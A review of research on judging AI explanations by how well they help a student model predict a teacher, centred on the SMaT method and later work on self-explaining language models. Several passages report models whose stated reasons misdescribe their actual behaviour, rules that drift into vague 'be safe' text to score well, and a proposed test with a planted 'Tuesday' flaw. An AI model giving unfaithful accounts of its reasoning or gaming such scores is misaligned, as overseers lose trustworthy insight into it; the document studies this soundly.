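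The low value at 500 reviews comes mainly from gradient × input. It was the best static explainer at that size, even though its AUC of .51 means it agreed with people no better than chance. With more reviews it became the worst. Last-layer attention rose from the worst static explainer at 500 reviews to the best at 2,000. The rank correlation between the simulability scores at those two sizes is only .03, so a user who picked an explainer by this score could choose a very different one depending on how many reviews the student had.

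The translation results are a second test of how closely simulability follows overall AUC. With 4,200 examples, the rank correlation between the two is fairly high, at about .72 for the source sentence and .75 for the translation, but there are large exceptions. On the source sentence, integrated gradients and averaged attention both have an AUC of .62, yet students reached a simulability of .709 with integrated gradients and .819 with averaged attention.

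For photographs, the volunteers' ranking of the methods agrees with the simulability results, but they strongly preferred SMaT to averaged attention even though the two differed by at most 0.6 points on that measure. The data support a loose association between how well explanations teach and how right they look to people. That association nearly disappears at one of the three IMDB training sizes, so "good proxy" is too strong a description.

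### A fair test for gradient methods?

SMaT's gains over gradient methods are harder to interpret than its gains over averaged attention, because several choices may have put the gradient methods at a disadvantage.

The student always explains itself with attention, whichever method explains the teacher. It can therefore reproduce a teacher's attention explanation by computing its own in the same way, but to match gradient scores it has to shift its attention toward a different kind of quantity. Fernandes and colleagues don't say why they always use attention for the student. The reason may be practical, since explaining the student with gradients would require an extra round of differentiation at each step, which takes a lot of computation.

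The teacher and student may also be unusually similar. In the usage example for the public code, *learning scaffold*, both are the same kind of model. If they also start from the same pretrained weights, each of the student's attention heads will already resemble the corresponding head in the teacher, making the teacher's attention especially easy to imitate.

Pruthi and colleagues anticipated a similar objection to their own experiments. They replied that attention also did well when students learned by predicting the marked words, even for a student with no attention mechanism. This is a reasonable defense of attention in general, but "Learning to Scaffold" doesn't test a student without attention. Gradient norm's success on translation shows that a method can still do well despite the mismatch in format.

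How the scores were converted into weights may have mattered more. Pruthi and colleagues used a top-10% rule, which gave every method's explanations the same amount of information. Fernandes and colleagues instead passed all gradient scores through softmax. They note that this change "might explain the difference in results", particularly the poor performance of the static explainers.

"Learning to Scaffold" doesn't spell out why, but two properties of softmax could hurt gradient methods. First, gradient × input and integrated gradients give a negative score to a word that pushed against the teacher's output, and softmax gives that word less weight than one that had no effect. The student therefore learns to ignore words that may have influenced the teacher strongly.

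Second, softmax depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose three words have scores of 0.03, 0.01 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329, which are so close that the student learns almost nothing from them. If the scores were 100 times larger, the weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Fernandes and colleagues don't describe rescaling the gradients before this step.

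Nearly uniform weights would explain an odd result. At all six training sizes on IMDB and CIFAR-100, students trained with gradient norm finished within half a point of students trained without explanations. Yet gradient norm ranked the words of a review almost as plausibly as averaged attention did (AUC of .65 against .68), and AUC depends only on the ranking. The small penalty weight that worked better for gradient methods would also make sense if students could learn little from their explanations. On translation, where the model outputs a score instead of class probabilities, the gradients may have been large enough to be useful. This is a conjecture that could be tested by measuring the weights.

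The change of format probably didn't hurt attention's results. When Pruthi and colleagues gave students the full set of attention weights in place of the top 10%, accuracy rose by 0.9 points with 500 examples and by 0.1 with 2,000.

To limit computation, Fernandes and colleagues made a smaller compromise with integrated gradients, using 10 steps between the blank input and the real one when training students but 50 when measuring plausibility. The students therefore learned from a rougher approximation than the one in the plausibility table. The researchers used vectors of zeros as the blank input after finding that other choices made little difference.

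### Missing baselines

The comparison omits LIME and SHAP. SHAP is a widely used method that divides a model's output among the input words with a formula from game theory. Fernandes and colleagues describe their five static explainers as commonly used and don't say why they left these two out. LIME had barely helped the BERT-base student in the earlier tests, so it might not have come close to SMaT's results, but those tests did not include SHAP.

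A random explainer would have been more informative. Random weights still give the student an extra target to match during training, and Pruthi and colleagues had found that random words alone could help some students. Gradient × input may have helped in the same way on IMDB. With 500 reviews, it raised agreement with the teacher by 3.1 points, though its scores were unrelated to the passages people highlighted. Either it carried information about the teacher that people would not recognize, or almost any extra target helps a student with so little data. A random explainer would help distinguish between these possibilities. The benefit of having any extra target could hardly account for SMaT's full gain of 9.8 points at that size, since the same kind of student gained only 1.3 points from averaged attention.

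The student without explanations may also be a weak baseline. With 1,000 IMDB reviews, it agreed with its teacher 83.4% of the time, while the corresponding BERT-base student in the earlier study reached 91.5%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the models and teachers differ. But Fernandes and colleagues trained their teachers with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, and their students with plain gradient descent, which usually trains transformers more slowly. Training the students with a better optimizer might have produced some of the same improvement as SMaT.

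All of these checks are feasible. *learning scaffold* has separate settings for static explainers and SMaT. It also includes the tool the volunteers used, so another group could repeat the image ranking with judges who don't know the researchers.

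## Does a good teaching score mean a good explanation?

SMaT's explanations helped students imitate the teacher, most clearly on movie reviews. Readers usually want more from an explanation, such as the reason for a particular mistake or a warning that the model relies on something it shouldn't. Whether explanations with a high teaching score meet those needs depends on what the student learned.

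### Why judge explanations by prediction?

Fernandes and colleagues argue that explanations are meant to communicate how a model behaves, and that simulability directly tests whether they do. They find diagnostic tests of attribution methods informative, but object that these tests don't measure whether an explanation communicates anything to the person using it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also favor prediction in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, because the true causes of a language model's behavior are usually unknown. They check whether an explanation helps predict what the model does when the input changes.

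Judging an explanation by how well it helps predict the model's behavior also separates the quality of the explanation from the quality of the model. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but a one-sentence statement of it is an excellent explanation, because a reader can use it to work out which harmful requests the model will answer. An explanation that gave a more sensible rule would sound more plausible but be less useful for predicting what this model does.

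Even so, Fernandes and colleagues end by urging caution about judging the quality of explanations "based only on simulability", especially where those judgments could affect society. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as complementary, and no single measure as sufficient for every use.

### The teacher or the task?

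The teacher is usually right, so a student can agree with it just by learning the task. The IMDB teacher labeled 91% of the test reviews correctly. A student that always gave the true label would therefore agree with the teacher on 91% of them, even if it had learned nothing about the teacher's mistakes.

To agree more often than that, the student has to repeat some of those mistakes. Let *a* be the teacher's accuracy and *s* the student's agreement with it. The teacher is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of the reviews, and the student disagrees with it on a share 1 − *s*. Even if every disagreement falls on a teacher error, the student still repeats at least this fraction of the errors:

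$$\frac{s-a}{1-a}.$$

The teacher classified about 91% of reviews correctly, so a student that agreed with it more often than that must have repeated some of its errors. With 2,000 training reviews, SMaT's student reached 92.84% agreement, so it repeated at least a fifth of the teacher's errors. The minimum is about a sixth with 1,000 reviews and a twentieth with 500, where agreement was 91.48%. The last figure could even be zero, because the teacher's 91% accuracy is rounded. On CIFAR-100, no student's agreement reached the teacher's accuracy of 89%, so the scores there don't show that any student repeated an error.

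These minimums assume an improbably good student. To repeat only a fifth of the errors at 92.84% agreement, the student would have to label about 98% of the reviews correctly, after learning from 2,000 labels supplied by a teacher that is right 91% of the time. On a task with two labels, the student's own accuracy *c* determines the exact fraction of errors it repeats:

$$m=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{s-c}{2(1-a)}.$$

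If this student were 90% accurate, it would have repeated about two-thirds of the teacher's errors. The published tables give the students' agreement with the teacher but not their accuracy, so the true fraction is unknown.

A student that repeats the teacher's errors may not have learned them from the teacher. Some reviews, such as sarcastic ones, are hard for any model, and a classifier trained on the true labels would get many of the same reviews wrong. Comparing the teacher with such a classifier would show how much agreement to expect just because some reviews are hard for both.

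On translation, the students clearly learned to reproduce the teacher's scores and not the human experts'. The teacher's scores correlate at .63 with the experts', so a student that matched the experts perfectly would also correlate at only .63 with the teacher. Students without explanations reached .75 to .79, and those trained with SMaT reached .82 to .86. Part of this agreement may reflect what any model would learn from the task. If the experts' scores contain random variation that no model can predict, two models trained separately on those scores could agree with each other much better than either agrees with the experts.

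Explanations can also teach the task without describing the teacher. If an explanation directs the student to words that express an opinion, the student will get better at recognizing opinions whether or not the teacher relied on those words. When Pruthi and colleagues gave a student passages that people had highlighted, the student's accuracy rose by 6 points, even though those highlights contained no information about a neural network's computations.

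Fernandes and colleagues distinguish SMaT from a 2021 method by Raghu and colleagues that learns "commentaries" on training examples. Commentaries help a model learn the real task and don't describe any particular model. If SMaT's students mainly learn to recognize opinions, its explanations work largely as commentaries. The explanations' high plausibility on movie reviews is consistent with their describing the teacher or working as commentaries, since marking opinion words would both teach the task and match what people highlight.

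### What the teaching score can miss

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether SMaT's explanations matched people's, but not whether they were faithful. The explainer can only reweight the teacher's attention, so its explanations are based on something the teacher computed. But Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention reveals what determined a model's output.

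One direct test, which "Learning to Scaffold" does not include, would use a teacher with a planted flaw. Suppose researchers train a teacher to label every review containing the word "Tuesday" as negative, and 1 review in 200 contains it. A faithful explanation of the teacher's outputs should highlight "Tuesday". But if half of those reviews are negative anyway, a student that never learns the flaw loses only about 0.25 percentage points of agreement with the teacher. That is less than the interquartile range for SMaT's students at 1,000 reviews, which ran from 92.28% to 92.83%. An explainer could therefore fail to reveal the flaw and still get an excellent score.

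The teaching score is also limited because students are tested only on ordinary inputs. Karvonen and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When they moved the show from first place on the list to last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the stated reason would have predicted the original choice correctly and been wrong only when the order changed.

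The same can happen with a movie-review classifier. If harsh words usually appear alongside low ratings such as "3/10", a student can imitate the teacher well without learning which of the two the teacher uses. Researchers can separate the two by changing one but not the other. Such tests measure counterfactual simulability, and most of the recent work on language models uses them.

### Language models as students

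Poché and colleagues found strong evidence that a student can score well by solving the task itself. They extended ConSim, an evaluation Poché published with other coauthors in 2025, and used language models to imitate text classifiers. The language model received the class names and, in most conditions, some of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. It then labeled new texts that came without explanations.

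By design, the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% with only a task description and the class names, so they repeated at least 40% of the classifier's errors. They had seen none of the classifier's outputs, which shows how much agreement on errors can come from the same texts being hard for both. On IMDB, the language models gave the true label almost every time, whatever else they received, so on an ordinary sample of reviews they would agree with a 91% accurate teacher about 91% of the time.

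Explanations raised the scores slightly with three of the four language models, but their quality seemed to matter little. In one comparison on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist", yet both methods averaged 71.2%. Explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where knowledge of the task was less useful. Poché and colleagues tested models with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might use explanations better.

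ConSim can also hide the class names so that the language model can't solve the task directly. An explanation can then score well just by revealing a hidden name, as in the "surgeon" example.

This second problem hardly affects trained students like those in "Learning to Scaffold". The student already receives the teacher's label for every training review, so the explanation has no hidden label to reveal, and SMaT's explanations are weights rather than words. SMaT also learns only a small number of head weights, which leaves little room for a hidden code.

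The first problem also applies here, though less directly. The small ELECTRA student starts without a description of the task, but it can learn the task from the teacher's mostly correct labels. Its training penalizes any mismatch with the explanations, so it can't ignore them as a language model reading a prompt can, but it can match them without learning anything distinctive about the teacher.

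Poché and colleagues' advice to include more of the model's errors in the test would therefore help here too. On a sample where the IMDB teacher is wrong half the time, a student that had only learned the task would score 50% instead of 91%, leaving much more room for a higher score if the student had also learned to predict the teacher's errors.

### Reading an explanation or learning from it

An explanation can help a student during training, a reader who has it at hand, or both. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both uses. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the goal was to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

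Hong and Roth altered the passage to find the sentence or word that most influenced the first answer, and some explanations named that sentence or word. The model wrote the other explanations, either as a justification after the answer or as a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning before it. In one test, a judge, GPT-5-mini, read the explanation before making its prediction. In the other, which follows Pruthi and colleagues, a smaller model trained on the answers and explanations but received no teacher explanations at test time.

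The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed the percentage of exactly correct predictions for two of the three models.

| Explanation | Judge, Llama | Judge, Mistral | Student, Llama | Student, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
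| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +15.3 | +3.3 |

Sentence attributions helped the judge a great deal but barely helped the trained students. For the third model, Qwen, the gains were 14.7 points for the judge and 0.2 for the students. Replacing GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge cut the gain for Llama from 16.9 points to 3.9.

The judge and the students were also given different information. Hong and Roth's printed prompts give the judge the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence may help partly by showing it some of the text. A random sentence raised the judge's score for Llama by 4.5 points. The students already had the passage, so a quotation had less to add. They also learned by writing explanations as text, whereas SMaT's students match attention weights, so the results don't contradict SMaT's gains. They do show that an explanation's value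 to a reader is a poor guide to its value in training.

Most of what the judge learned from chain of thought was also about the passage and the questions rather than the particular model. Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, and Qwen's reasoning improved them by 22.8.

### Training language models to explain themselves

Several groups have since trained language models to give explanations that make their behavior easier to predict. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, credit Hase and others (2020) with training models for this purpose. Unlike SMaT, their method changes the model being explained.

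In their main setting, they add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. Another language model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning and predicts how the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make the cue's influence clear, then trains on the new version. The first model may still follow the professor, as long as its reasoning shows this.

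This raised the simulator's score by about 35 points. The score combines how often the simulator detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids false alarms. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

The gain was only 2 points when Hase and Potts tested more general changes, such as asking about a different entity or replacing "most" with "least". This test was hard because they kept only questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator couldn't predict the model's answers just by solving the task. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers rather than better reasoning, since a simulator that saw only the answers also improved. A fifth dataset showed no gain. Training with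 cues didn't improve results on general changes, and training on general changes didn't improve results with cues. Training with cues also barely helped when the cues argued against an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between 35 and 2 points as a sign that tests with planted cues may overstate how well a method works in general. In these tests, the reasoning has to reveal only one known influence, while ordinary behavior has more varied causes that nobody knows in advance.

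Pres and colleagues reward a language model when its description of its behavior matches its actual responses. In their safety experiment, Llama-3.1-8B writes a rule for handling a type of request and separately responds to a request of that type. A panel of language-model judges then scores whether the response follows the rule. The researchers can train the model to change either its rule or its behavior so that the two match.

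Training only the rules made them much more informative. When another model, Gemini, used a rule to write requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused 92% of them, up from 36% before training. Pres and colleagues also measured how much the rules improved Gemini's predictions of Llama's refusals, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. This score rose from −0.09 to 0.81, where a negative score means that the rules made Gemini's predictions worse. Training only the behavior made Llama safer but lowered the score from −0.09 to −0.29.

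Without safeguards, the rules often became vague statements such as "be safe", which are consistent with almost any response. SMaT has an advantage here because its explainer's score improves only when the student's predictions do, so an explanation with no information doesn't raise it. SMaT also can't raise the score by making the teacher simpler or more predictable, because the teacher never changes.

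Karvonen and colleagues used imitation to train models to explain their behavior, instead of rewarding predictability. An investigating model looked for surprising behavior in another model, edited the prompt, and measured what changed. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". They then trained two Qwen models to write the investigators' reports as explanations of their own behavior.

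Five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, used these explanations to predict whether particular edits would change the behavior. The trained explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. They helped the weakest simulators but misled the strongest, which already did well with the original conversation alone. The same explanations would therefore look good or bad depending on which simulator scored them.

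Training on the predictions themselves worked better, though neither model trained this way learned to explain the behavior it predicted. Qwen3-8B learned to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change its behavior, and did about as well as Opus 4.8. Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's behavior equally well after training on the same data, so Qwen's success didn't depend on special access to its own workings.
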